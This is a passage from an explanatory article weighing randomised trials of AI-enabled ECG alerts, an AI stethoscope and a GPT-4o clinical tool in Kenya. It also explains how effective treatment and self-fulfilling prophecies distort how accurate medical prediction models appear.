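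Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the usual-care group. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events happen in two groups, was 1.50 (confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). The relative gain was similar to EAGLE's but came about differently.

| Patients flagged by the network | Usual care | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 583 | 629 |
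| Seen by a cardiologist | 137 (23.5%) | 184 (29.3%) |
| Had an echocardiogram | 248 (42.5%) | 231 (36.7%) |
| Low ejection fraction found | 50 | 79 |
| Of these, 31% to 50% | 33 | 64 |
| Of these, 30% or less | 17 | 15 |

The alert group had more diagnoses from fewer scans. About a third of the scans of flagged patients showed a low ejection fraction, compared with a fifth under usual care. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts led doctors to consult cardiologists, who were better at choosing whom to scan. They decided to look at consultations only after seeing the results, and they call the explanation hypothesis-generating. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, repeats the explanation more confidently.

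Consultations can explain only part of the gain. Of the 29 extra diagnoses among flagged patients, 19 were in patients who saw a cardiologist and 10 were in patients who did not, even though doctors ordered 45 fewer scans for the patients without a consultation. It is hard to see how a warning that applied to every flagged patient helped doctors choose among them. Perhaps it made them review the symptoms and notes. Or the alert group may have contained more patients with weak hearts by chance.

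The trial's registration is also a problem. Researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. This team had registered an ejection fraction of 35% or less, measured over 90 days in 84,000 patients at several centres. They changed the cutoff, the period and the number of patients, and updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the last patient's ECG. Tsai and colleagues disclose this and say they made the changes early on for clinical reasons. The new cutoff matters because the alerts didn't increase diagnoses of the most severe cases. Counting unflagged patients too, each group had 18 new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 30% or less. The gain was largest between 31% and 40%, so the original outcome might still have favoured the alerts, but we can't tell from the published breakdown.

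Deaths within 30 days were almost the same in the two groups, 4.3% with alerts and 4.5% without.

### Pooling the trials

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with a third, which tested AI screening on 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They estimate that AI-ECG raises the number of new diagnoses by 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened.

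The Nigerian trial is hard to compare with the other two. Its protocol required an echocardiogram at the start for every woman in the AI group, while women in the other group had usual care. Ultrasound alone would therefore find more weak hearts in the AI group, whatever the AI's output. That group's screening also included a digital stethoscope. But the trial is small, so the pooled figure depends mostly on the other two.

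Ahmed and colleagues also report that 20% to 34% of the flagged patients who had a scan had a low ejection fraction. The lower figure is a mistake, because it is EAGLE's 19.5%, the share of all flagged patients, scanned or not. Among those scanned in EAGLE, the share was about 39%, higher than in the Taipei hospital. Ahmed and colleagues describe the certainty of the main finding as high in their text. In their table they rate it low, because clinicians knew which group they were in and the trials measured different things. The low rating seems fairer for the size of the effect. But the evidence that alerts lead to somewhat more diagnoses is reasonably good, since two different networks had this effect in two very different settings.

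### SAGE and other unfinished trials

EchoNext has no published trial result of this kind yet. The SAGE trial, which should supply one, is testing whether screening ECGs with EchoNext in emergency departments improves the detection and management of structural heart disease. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* says the developers launched the trial across eight departments, and Physics World reported in 2025 that it would end in 2026. The only result published from it so far is the case of one patient, the man who needed a heart transplant.

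SAGE is testing the software together with follow-up by the research team, which called that patient back for his ultrasound. A hospital that bought EchoNext but had nobody to phone patients could get a different result.

SAGE may also be harder to interpret because EchoNext is already in use. NewYork-Presbyterian says clinicians can now submit ECGs to EchoNext for free through OpenEvidence, an online service for doctors. As more of them do so, usual care will increasingly include EchoNext, so comparisons with it will understate EchoNext's effect.

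A second trial, HEART-AI, is randomising the use of a modified EchoNext. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the researchers expect it to double the rate of diagnosis within 90 days, and they will also measure how soon patients get an ultrasound. Mayo Clinic's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study Of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* describes another cluster-randomised trial, this one for low ejection fraction in outpatients. It will count only ejection fractions of 40% or less, which makes it a stricter test than EAGLE. All of these trials mainly measure detection, so they won't show whether patients live longer.

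### An alert that reduced deaths

A trial in Taiwan did measure deaths. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 patients of 39 doctors. Their network estimates a patient's risk of dying from any cause. When it rated the risk as high, doctors in the alert group received an AI report and warning messages, while the other group had conventional care. High risk meant above the 95th percentile for the overall population. About 10% of hospital patients exceeded this cutoff because they are sicker than average.

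Fewer patients died in this trial's alert group, though there was little reason to expect much benefit from warning doctors that a patient may die without advising them what to do.

| | Usual care | Alert | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 90 days, all patients | 4.3% | 3.6% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Died within 90 days, high-risk patients | about 23% | about 16% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
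| Died of a cardiac cause, high-risk patients | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

The overall hazard ratio of 0.83 is a relative reduction of 17%. The absolute reduction is 0.7 percentage points, so the system would need to screen the ECGs of roughly 143 patients to avoid one death (1 ÷ 0.007). The uncertainty is large. Applying the two ends of the confidence interval to the usual-care death rate gives a range of 78 to 2,300 patients screened per death avoided.

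The cardiologist Eric Topol, in his newsletter *Ground Truths*, gives the absolute reduction in deaths among high-risk patients as 7 per 100, or about one death avoided for every 14 alerts. The approximate death rates in the table are based on this figure. High-risk patients were a tenth of the total, so a 7-point reduction among them lowers the overall death rate by 0.7 points, which is enough to account for the whole benefit. The effect appeared among the patients who triggered alerts, as expected if the alerts caused it. The researchers had planned this subgroup analysis in advance, and the difference in effect between high-risk and other patients was larger than chance would easily produce (P = 0.026).

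Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had deaths as its main outcome. He called this trial's result remarkable and said it was as good as or better than those of medicine's most effective treatments, such as statins for people who already have heart disease. An effect that large from a message is a reason to examine the trial closely.

### Reasons for doubt

The main result is barely statistically significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly 290 patients died in the alert group and 340 in the other. With a handful more deaths in the alert group, the confidence interval would have included no effect. Results that narrowly reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because the same trial with slightly worse luck would have fallen short, so the real reduction is probably smaller than 17%.

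The large reduction in cardiac deaths is based on very few deaths. With about 800 high-risk patients in each group, 2.4% is about 19 deaths and 0.2% is one or two. A hazard ratio of 0.07 would mean that the alerts prevented 93% of cardiac deaths, which is too large an effect to believe for any treatment, let alone a warning. Deciding which deaths were cardiac also takes judgment.

Mortality among high-risk patients fell by 7 percentage points, of which only about 2 came from fewer cardiac deaths. In the usual-care group, a high-risk ECG also predicted death from cancer and sepsis, so the network seems to recognise people who are seriously ill in general, much as the Swedish sudden-death model does. In the Swedish study, a fall in deaths that a defibrillator could not have prevented was a sign of confounding. A fall in non-cardiac deaths is less suspicious here, because random assignment should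 have made the groups similar, and because high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which can prevent many kinds of death. A warning could plausibly lead a doctor to catch sepsis earlier, but it seems much less likely to prevent a death from cancer.

Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explained how the alerts reduced deaths. Doctors may have responded equally well to any credible warning. Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine signs such as pulse and blood pressure. The network's risk estimates were correlated with one of these scores, as well as with age and heart rate. The trial compared an AI alert with no alert, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on the AI. A third group, whose doctors received the same messages based on a conventional score, would have shown that. Earlier research on alerts from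 conventional scores has been discouraging, which counts somewhat in the AI's favour.

Another difficulty is spillover between patients. The trial randomised patients, and each doctor treated about 400 of them, so most doctors would have had patients in both groups. Doctors who learned from the alerts what a dangerously ill patient's ECG looked like might have begun to recognise similar patients in the usual-care group, which would make the alerts look less useful than they are. Competition for beds would make them look more useful. If an alert secures the last intensive care bed for one patient, and a usual-care patient who would otherwise have had it dies, the results would show a life saved in one group and a life lost in the other. That would look like a large benefit, although the hospital had saved no more lives overall. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this, but it would take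 many hospitals.

This trial took place at two hospitals, both in Taiwan. Several of the researchers may profit from the algorithm, which their institution has licensed to the computer manufacturer Quanta. They have released the code for training such a network but not the trained network itself, so outsiders can't repeat the trial with the same model unless the owners cooperate. No other group appears to have reproduced the result. The closest attempt is the Taipei inpatient trial, by many of the same researchers, in which alerts had no effect on deaths. Those alerts were about weak pumping rather than the risk of dying, and the follow-up was only 30 days, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that an ECG alert alone is not enough to save lives.

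Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, calculated the cost of the benefit. Average medical spending was $6,204 per patient in the alert group and $5,803 in the control group, with higher spending on drugs and intensive care. That comes to $59,500 for each death avoided, but the confidence interval runs from a small saving to about $386,000. The analysis uses the same patients and deaths, so it adds no new evidence that the alerts work. It also stops at 90 days, and the cost per death avoided means little without knowing how long the survivors lived, particularly since many of these patients were very ill.

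Still, the trial measured a hard outcome in nearly 16,000 people, and the benefit was concentrated among the patients expected to benefit. It is the best evidence so far that showing doctors an AI-ECG output can save lives. A hospital system elsewhere should wait for a second trial by a different team before counting on saving one life in every 143 patients.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

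The largest recent trial found no benefit. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomised 205 general practices in Britain with more than 1.5 million registered patients. Doctors in 96 practices received a digital stethoscope that records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG. Three algorithms then give a yes or no for low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

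After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in those practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02. At the upper end of that interval, introducing the device would have raised diagnoses by only 2%.

The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which compares people by what they received instead of the group they were in. They compared patients who had been examined with the device to similar patients in the other practices. The results were very different, with 2.33 times as many diagnoses of heart failure, 3.45 times as many of atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as many of valve disease among the examined patients. The team had presented these figures at a conference in August 2025, and British newspapers and broadcasters reported a success. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points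 out that the trial had already finished by then and only the analysis changed. He argues that the per-protocol figures are no longer randomised evidence, because they depend on how well the researchers could match the patients. The figures also cover only about half of the people examined, since the team could not link the rest to their records.

Doctors choose to listen to the hearts of people who are breathless or whose pulse feels wrong, and those people are more likely to get a heart diagnosis with or without AI. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's article, notes that the patients examined with the device were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease, and questions how far matching can correct for that.

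The researchers' explanation is that the device works but doctors seldom used it. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of them as saying that use declined in some practices because it added steps to routine care and did not fit well with the electronic records. Low use is certainly part of the explanation, since the practices recorded only 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, which means fewer than 2% of patients were exposed to the AI.

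But low use doesn't fully reconcile the two results. If the device multiplied heart failure diagnoses by 2.33 among 1.8% of patients, and those patients had only an average risk, diagnoses in the whole practice should have risen by about 2.4%, which is just above the top of the trial's confidence interval. If the patients examined had five times the average risk, which is plausible for people whose hearts a doctor wants to listen to, the rise should have been about 12%, and the trial would probably have detected it. So the true effect of an examination is likely to be well below 2.33. Some patients diagnosed with the device may also have been diagnosed a few months later without it, in which case the AI brought their diagnoses forward without adding to the year's total.

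### What the results apply to

EAGLE and TRICORDER both gave primary care doctors an AI that screens for weak hearts, but only EAGLE increased diagnoses. One difference is that EAGLE required less work from doctors. Its network analysed ECGs that clinicians had already ordered, and the result arrived by email. In TRICORDER, a doctor had to remember to use the device and make a recording before there was any output to act on.

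A positive trial therefore supports the AI together with the response to it. EAGLE's result depends on the network, the threshold, an email with reminders, and clinics that could arrange an ultrasound. The Taiwanese result also depends on hospitals having intensive care beds to move people into. If a developer changes the threshold, or a hospital replaces the email with a line in a crowded report, the accuracy studies may still apply, but the trial can no longer be assumed to. A positive trial also does not show that the AI was right about any one patient. About five in six of the high-risk patients in Taiwan's alert group were alive after 90 days, and nobody can tell which of them the alert saved.

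A null result has several possible explanations. The AI may be wrong too often, or it may be right about patients whose doctors already suspected the disease. Doctors may not see the output, may not believe it, or may believe it but have no scanner available. In a trial that counts deaths, doctors may act correctly on the output and the treatment may still not reduce deaths. The trial may also have been too small. The remedy depends on the cause, and ranges from retraining the network to hiring someone who can perform ultrasounds.

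EAGLE's design would have helped narrow down the possible explanations for a null result. Because the network also analysed the usual-care group's ECGs, the researchers could have checked whether flagged patients there were getting diagnoses anyway, and whether flagged patients in the alert group were getting more scans. TRICORDER's researchers could not do this because practices without the device had no recordings to analyse, so they were left with the per-protocol comparison. They could have given the stethoscope to every practice and randomised after each recording, showing the doctor the AI's answer for half of the examinations and storing it unseen for the other half. That trial would not have tested whether introducing the device leads to more diagnoses of heart failure, which was TRICORDER's main question, but it would have tested whether the answer made any difference to a doctor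 who had already made the recording.

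## Why a correct prediction may not help, and how treatment distorts the record

Apart from the Taiwanese mortality trial, the large trials of AI-ECG have mainly counted new diagnoses rather than strokes and deaths, which would take more patients and more years to count. A diagnosis in such a trial is a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure in place of a hard outcome because it is quicker or easier to obtain. It is a good substitute only if improving it also improves the hard outcome. In one famous cardiology trial, the surrogate improved but the hard outcome got worse.

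### Drugs that suppressed irregular beats

After a heart attack, some people's ventricles produce extra beats that come too early, and people with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that could suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a design that favoured the drugs. Researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and checked the effect with a portable ECG recorder. They then randomised only the 1,727 patients whose premature beats a drug had suppressed to receive either that drug or a placebo. So the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

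Over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). Among patients taking the drugs, 33 died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo, so the drugs more than tripled the rate of the events they were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

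Premature beats correctly predict which people are at higher risk, but a sign can predict death without causing it. Damaged heart muscle could produce both the premature beats and the fatal rhythm. Removing the beats would then leave the damage in place, and a drug strong enough to remove them may have other effects on the heart. The same could happen with a sign an AI discovers. A drug that sharpened the slurred downstroke in the Swedish sudden-death study might lower a patient's risk score without making the patient safer.

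Even a trial that counts deaths applies only to the kind of patients it tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result too broadly. The trial enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, but doctors also avoided flecainide in patients with other heart muscle diseases, for whom they had no direct evidence of harm.

### More atrial fibrillation found, few strokes prevented

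Finding atrial fibrillation looks like a safer surrogate, because anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots, are known to reduce strokes in people whose atrial fibrillation was found in ordinary care. The Danish LOOP trial tested whether looking much harder for the condition would prevent more strokes (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021, *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*). It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one risk factor for stroke besides age but no known atrial fibrillation. A quarter were assigned to have a small heart monitor implanted under the skin. If it recorded an episode lasting at least six minutes, the researchers recommended an anticoagulant.

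| After about five years | Monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Had a stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Had a major bleed | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The hazard ratio for stroke or another clot was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05), so LOOP did not rule out a reduction of a fifth, which would be worth having. The researchers had made the trial large enough to detect a 35% reduction. That was ambitious because doctors link only about 20% of strokes to atrial fibrillation, although another 30% have no known cause and some of those may come from unrecorded episodes. If the difference in LOOP was real, monitoring prevented one stroke for every 90 people monitored, or for every 15 extra people who took an anticoagulant. Major bleeds rose by nearly as much as strokes fell, though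 that difference could also be due to chance. Death rates were almost identical, at 11.2% and 11.3%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Atrial Fibrillation Detected by Continuous ECG Monitoring Using Implantable Loop Recorder* (2021).

The effect was probably small partly because the monitor found a milder form of the condition. Among people in whom it detected atrial fibrillation, the median time spent in that rhythm was 0.13%, or about two minutes a day. People whose atrial fibrillation happens to show up on a ten-second ECG usually have much more of it. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation* cautions that LOOP was not designed to compare people with more and less atrial fibrillation, so the trial doesn't prove that anticoagulants are useless for everyone with brief episodes.

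Other trials have used less intensive monitoring. *SAFER* (Mant, Dymond and Williams, 2026) lists the five that followed people for strokes or similar outcomes after prolonged screening.

| Trial | People | Screening | Relative rate of the main outcome (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKESTOP | 28,768 | Handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks | 0.96 (0.92–1.00), for strokes, other clots, major bleeds and deaths combined |
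| STROKESTOP II | 28,712 | Handheld ECG four times a day for two weeks, if a blood marker was raised | 0.96 (0.86–1.06) |
| GUARD-AF | 11,905 | ECG patch for two weeks | 1.10 (0.69–1.75) |
| LOOP | 6,004 | Implanted monitor for about three years | 0.80 (0.61–1.05) |
| AMALFI | 5,040 | ECG patch for two weeks | 1.08 (0.76–1.53) |

*Clinical outcomes of atrial fibrillation screening* (Langén, Winstén and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven trials with 76,458 participants, including all of these except AMALFI. Screening reduced strokes and other clots by 7%, which was barely statistically significant, and without LOOP the reduction was no longer significant. The researchers estimate that doctors would have to screen 148 people aged 75 to prevent one stroke over ten years, with a confidence interval of 79 to 2,501. Screening had no measurable effect on deaths.

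Even the 7% may not come from finding atrial fibrillation. The two STROKESTOP trials contribute most of the data, and in both, the screened and unscreened groups took anticoagulants at similar rates. Langén and colleagues suggest that the invitation may have prompted people to see a doctor about other risks, such as high blood pressure. But only about half of the people invited took part, which would dilute any real benefit. The evidence so far suggests that screening prevents a few strokes at best.

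Official advice therefore differs. The European Society of Cardiology says doctors should consider screening people aged 75 and over, and those aged 65 to 74 who have other risk factors. The US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence insufficient. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend screening and is waiting for the results of SAFER, a British trial that has randomised about 89,000 people. Mant and colleagues, who run the trial, hope to report in 2028.

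Wearable devices keep getting better at finding atrial fibrillation. In the EQUAL trial, which HMP Global Learning Network reported in 2026, smartwatch screening found new cases in 9.6% of older adults at high risk of stroke, compared with 2.3% under usual care. But the American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) describes the devices' effect on strokes and deaths as inconsistent.

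An AI that predicts atrial fibrillation could improve on this by identifying the people whose atrial fibrillation is dangerous. LOOP provides some evidence for this, since monitoring reduced strokes and other clots by 40% among participants with high levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. But researchers found this only in a later analysis, and STROKESTOP II, which used the same marker to decide whom to monitor closely, found little benefit overall.

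The Mayo Clinic network may have an advantage here because it was trained on ordinary ten-second ECGs. Someone who spends half their time in atrial fibrillation is far more likely to show it on such a short recording than someone who has it for two minutes a day, so the network's positive examples probably came mostly from people who were often in atrial fibrillation. This gives some reason to hope that the cases it finds are worth treating, but BEAGLE did not test this.

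### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

A trial of a more general AI system had a similar problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The tool used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to read the notes a clinician typed during a visit and offer advice on diagnosis and treatment. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it.

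Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it.

After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favours the tool even though the raw percentages don't. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. If patients there were more likely to get worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look less effective than it was. The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which means no effect. Agweyu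 and colleagues give a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

So the trial doesn't show that the tool failed to help patients. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. But the trial does show that an AI can improve a clinician's notes much more easily than a patient's health. The tool commented directly on the notes, and the experts then graded those notes. For the patient to benefit, the clinician also had to change the treatment, the patient had to take it, and the illness had to be one that would not have cleared up anyway.

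Some of the benefit seems to have been lost at the first of those steps. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial also found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

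An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics had found that a nearly identical tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. That reduction and the better notes in the trial are real improvements that experts can see by reading the records. Anyone relying only on this evidence would have expected a clearer benefit to patients than the trial found.

### When good treatment makes a model look wrong

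Treatment that works creates a different problem, because it changes the outcomes that researchers use to score the prediction. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly gives each a 10% risk of dying within a year without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000, the treatment halves the risk, and 50 die instead of 100. The model now seems to have overstated the risk twofold, although it was right about what would have happened without treatment.

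If the developers take this at face value, they might refit the model to the new records, and it would then predict a 5% risk for the same kind of patient. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 8%, they will stop treating these patients, and deaths will return to 100 in every 1,000. The next refit would raise the predicted risk back to 10%, and the cycle could start over.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns that a patient with a severe infection will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure doesn't drop, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model appears, and doctors may stop trusting it.

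How much treatment distorts the record for AI-ECG depends on what the network predicts. An alert for a weak heart leads to an ultrasound within days or weeks, and treatment will rarely have changed the heart much by then. Treatment has much more time to change the outcome when the network predicts death over months or a year. In the Taiwanese mortality trial, fewer high-risk patients died when their doctors received alerts, so the death rate in the alert group alone would understate the risk these patients faced without an alert.

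Treatment can also distort the record before anyone uses the model. If doctors have long treated a certain kind of patient effectively, few of those patients will have died, and a network trained on their records will learn that they are at low risk. A doctor who then withheld the treatment because of the low score would be removing what had kept the risk low.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

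The opposite happens when doctors use a prediction of a poor outcome as a reason to do less. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to anyone whose chance of survival is below 10%. Suppose a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They no longer get ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients.

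Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save a fifth of these patients. Because none of them receive it, the hospital's records would contain only correct predictions, and the hospital would never find out about the improvement.

Some of these patients would have died even on ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a patient would have died on ECMO, withholding it didn't cause the death, but it still prevented anyone from learning whether the prediction was right. Nobody can tell from one patient's record whether that patient would have survived on ECMO.

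van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC stays the same or even rises. Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects of pointless treatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model relies on how fast the tumour is growing, since people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital ends up withholding it from the patients whom it helps most.

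Suppose 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and 1,000 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. If the hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, their six-month survival drops to 20%. The model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the groups.

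The next table compares this with the 1,000 flagged patients from the earlier example and adds 9,000 unflagged patients with a 1% risk of death.

| | Treating patients at high risk | Withholding treatment from patients expected to die |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before doctors used the model | 190 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 |
| Deaths afterwards | 140 of 10,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 |
| AUC before | 0.72 | 0.60 |
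| AUC afterwards | 0.63 | 0.71 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw the model that saved 50 lives and keep the one that cost 200.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat one of two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's care changes, so any change in the gap between the groups must come from that group doing better or worse. If people know what doctors did before and which group they treat now, they can work out from the change in AUC whether the model helped or harmed. The researchers' simulations show that harmful cases do not require unusually strong treatment effects. Real hospitals are messier, because doctors already treat some patients and not others and don't always follow the model, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave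 those cases to future work.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the same simple case, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either doctors treat the same people as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because a model that led doctors to stop an ineffective treatment with unpleasant side effects would help patients without changing their survival. But when a model is meant to prevent deaths, calibration that stays perfect suggests that using the model has not reduced them.

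Calibration at least shows the direction of a change. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did, which should worry the hospital. Ordinary monitoring may still miss the significance of this shortfall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on how well the model predicts, and argue that regulators should look first at changes in treatment and patient outcomes.

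### Changes in patients, machines and practice

A model's performance can also drift for reasons unrelated to its own influence. The mix of patients changes when a hospital opens a new heart clinic or a screening programme brings in healthier people. The positive predictive value then changes even if the network works exactly as before.

ECG machines change too, for example when a manufacturer's update alters how they filter the signal. In the four-site study of Mayo's algorithm, a filter stopped the software from giving any result, which is easy to notice. A filter that slightly raised every score would be harder to detect, because the output would still look normal.

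Changes in medical practice can also affect how much a correct prediction helps. Langén and colleagues note that the stroke risk of people newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, before they take an anticoagulant, has fallen. Doctors now treat other causes of stroke better, and more sensitive devices find milder cases. A network could therefore detect atrial fibrillation as accurately as it did ten years ago, but each correct detection would prevent fewer strokes.

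These changes can hide one another. If a hospital's patients become twice as ill while treatment halves their risk, the model will still appear perfectly calibrated.

A model needs correcting if a new machine has made it less accurate, but not if it only looks worse because doctors are preventing the deaths it predicts. A hospital can check for a machine problem by recording the same people on the old and new machines and comparing the model's scores. To check for a treatment effect, it needs to know which patients doctors treated because of the model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow it closely and the predicted events stop happening, the apparent errors may be cases where treatment prevented the event.

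### Recovering the true risk

The simplest way to learn what would have happened without the model is to withhold its output from the doctors of a randomly chosen group of patients. The usual-care group in EAGLE served this purpose during the trial, and a hospital could keep a small group like it permanently. As long as doctors treat these patients as they would have before the model arrived, the patients' outcomes will show whether the original predictions still hold.

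People who are held out may miss a treatment that works. In the example of the 1,000 flagged patients, each person held out has a 10% risk of dying instead of 5%. To measure the 10% to within two percentage points, the hospital would need to hold out about 860 people, and about 43 of them would die who would have lived with treatment. No hospital could justify that once it knew the treatment worked. As with silent deployment, holding patients out is easier to defend while nobody knows whether acting on the output helps. It is also easier to defend when there are too few scanners to test everyone flagged, because choosing at random is then as fair as any other method.

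Another approach is to include the effect of treatment in the model, which then estimates the patient's risk with and without a given treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. Developers can build such models from ordinary records if they correct for how doctors chose whom to treat. One method gives extra weight to untreated patients similar to those doctors usually treat.

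For example, suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients are frail, with a 16% risk of death if untreated, and the other half are robust, with a 4% risk. Doctors treat 90% of the frail patients and 50% of the robust ones. That leaves 50 frail patients untreated, of whom 8 die, and 250 robust ones, of whom 10 die. The death rate among these 300 patients is 6%, which is too low because most of them are robust. Each untreated frail patient represents ten frail patients and each untreated robust patient represents two robust ones, so the corrected number of deaths is (8 × 10) + (10 × 2) = 100 in 1,000, which matches the true risk of 10%.

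The calculation puts no lives at risk, but it works only if the records include whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others. If doctors judged frailty by watching patients walk into the room and never wrote it down, nobody could apply the weights. The calculation also requires some untreated patients of every kind. The more faithfully doctors follow a model, the fewer such patients remain, and if doctors treated every frail patient, the records could not show what happens to frail patients without treatment.

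Developers could also reduce the model's influence on its training data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This would slow the fall from a 9% chance of survival to 0% in the ECMO example. But it leaves less data to learn from, and the older, uninfluenced records go out of date.

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial, like EAGLE, the best test of whether using a model is safe. Such a trial compares how patients fare, so it doesn't matter whether treatment has made the predictions look wrong. The drawbacks are cost and time. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, during which patients and practice may change enough to make the model outdated. LOOP enrolled its first participant in 2014 and reported in 2021.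 AI models can change even faster than medicine does, and Agweyu and colleagues say their Kenyan result should be read as a benchmark for its time, since newer models are likely to reason better than the one they tested.

Hospitals could get some of the benefit of repeated trials by introducing each new version of a model in a few randomly chosen clinics first and comparing them with the rest. This would require little beyond running two versions side by side for a while. A few months of data from a few clinics might be enough to detect a change in the number of scans or diagnoses, but rarely a change in deaths, so hospitals would be relying on surrogate endpoints again.

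## Which outputs of more general AI can be tested by results

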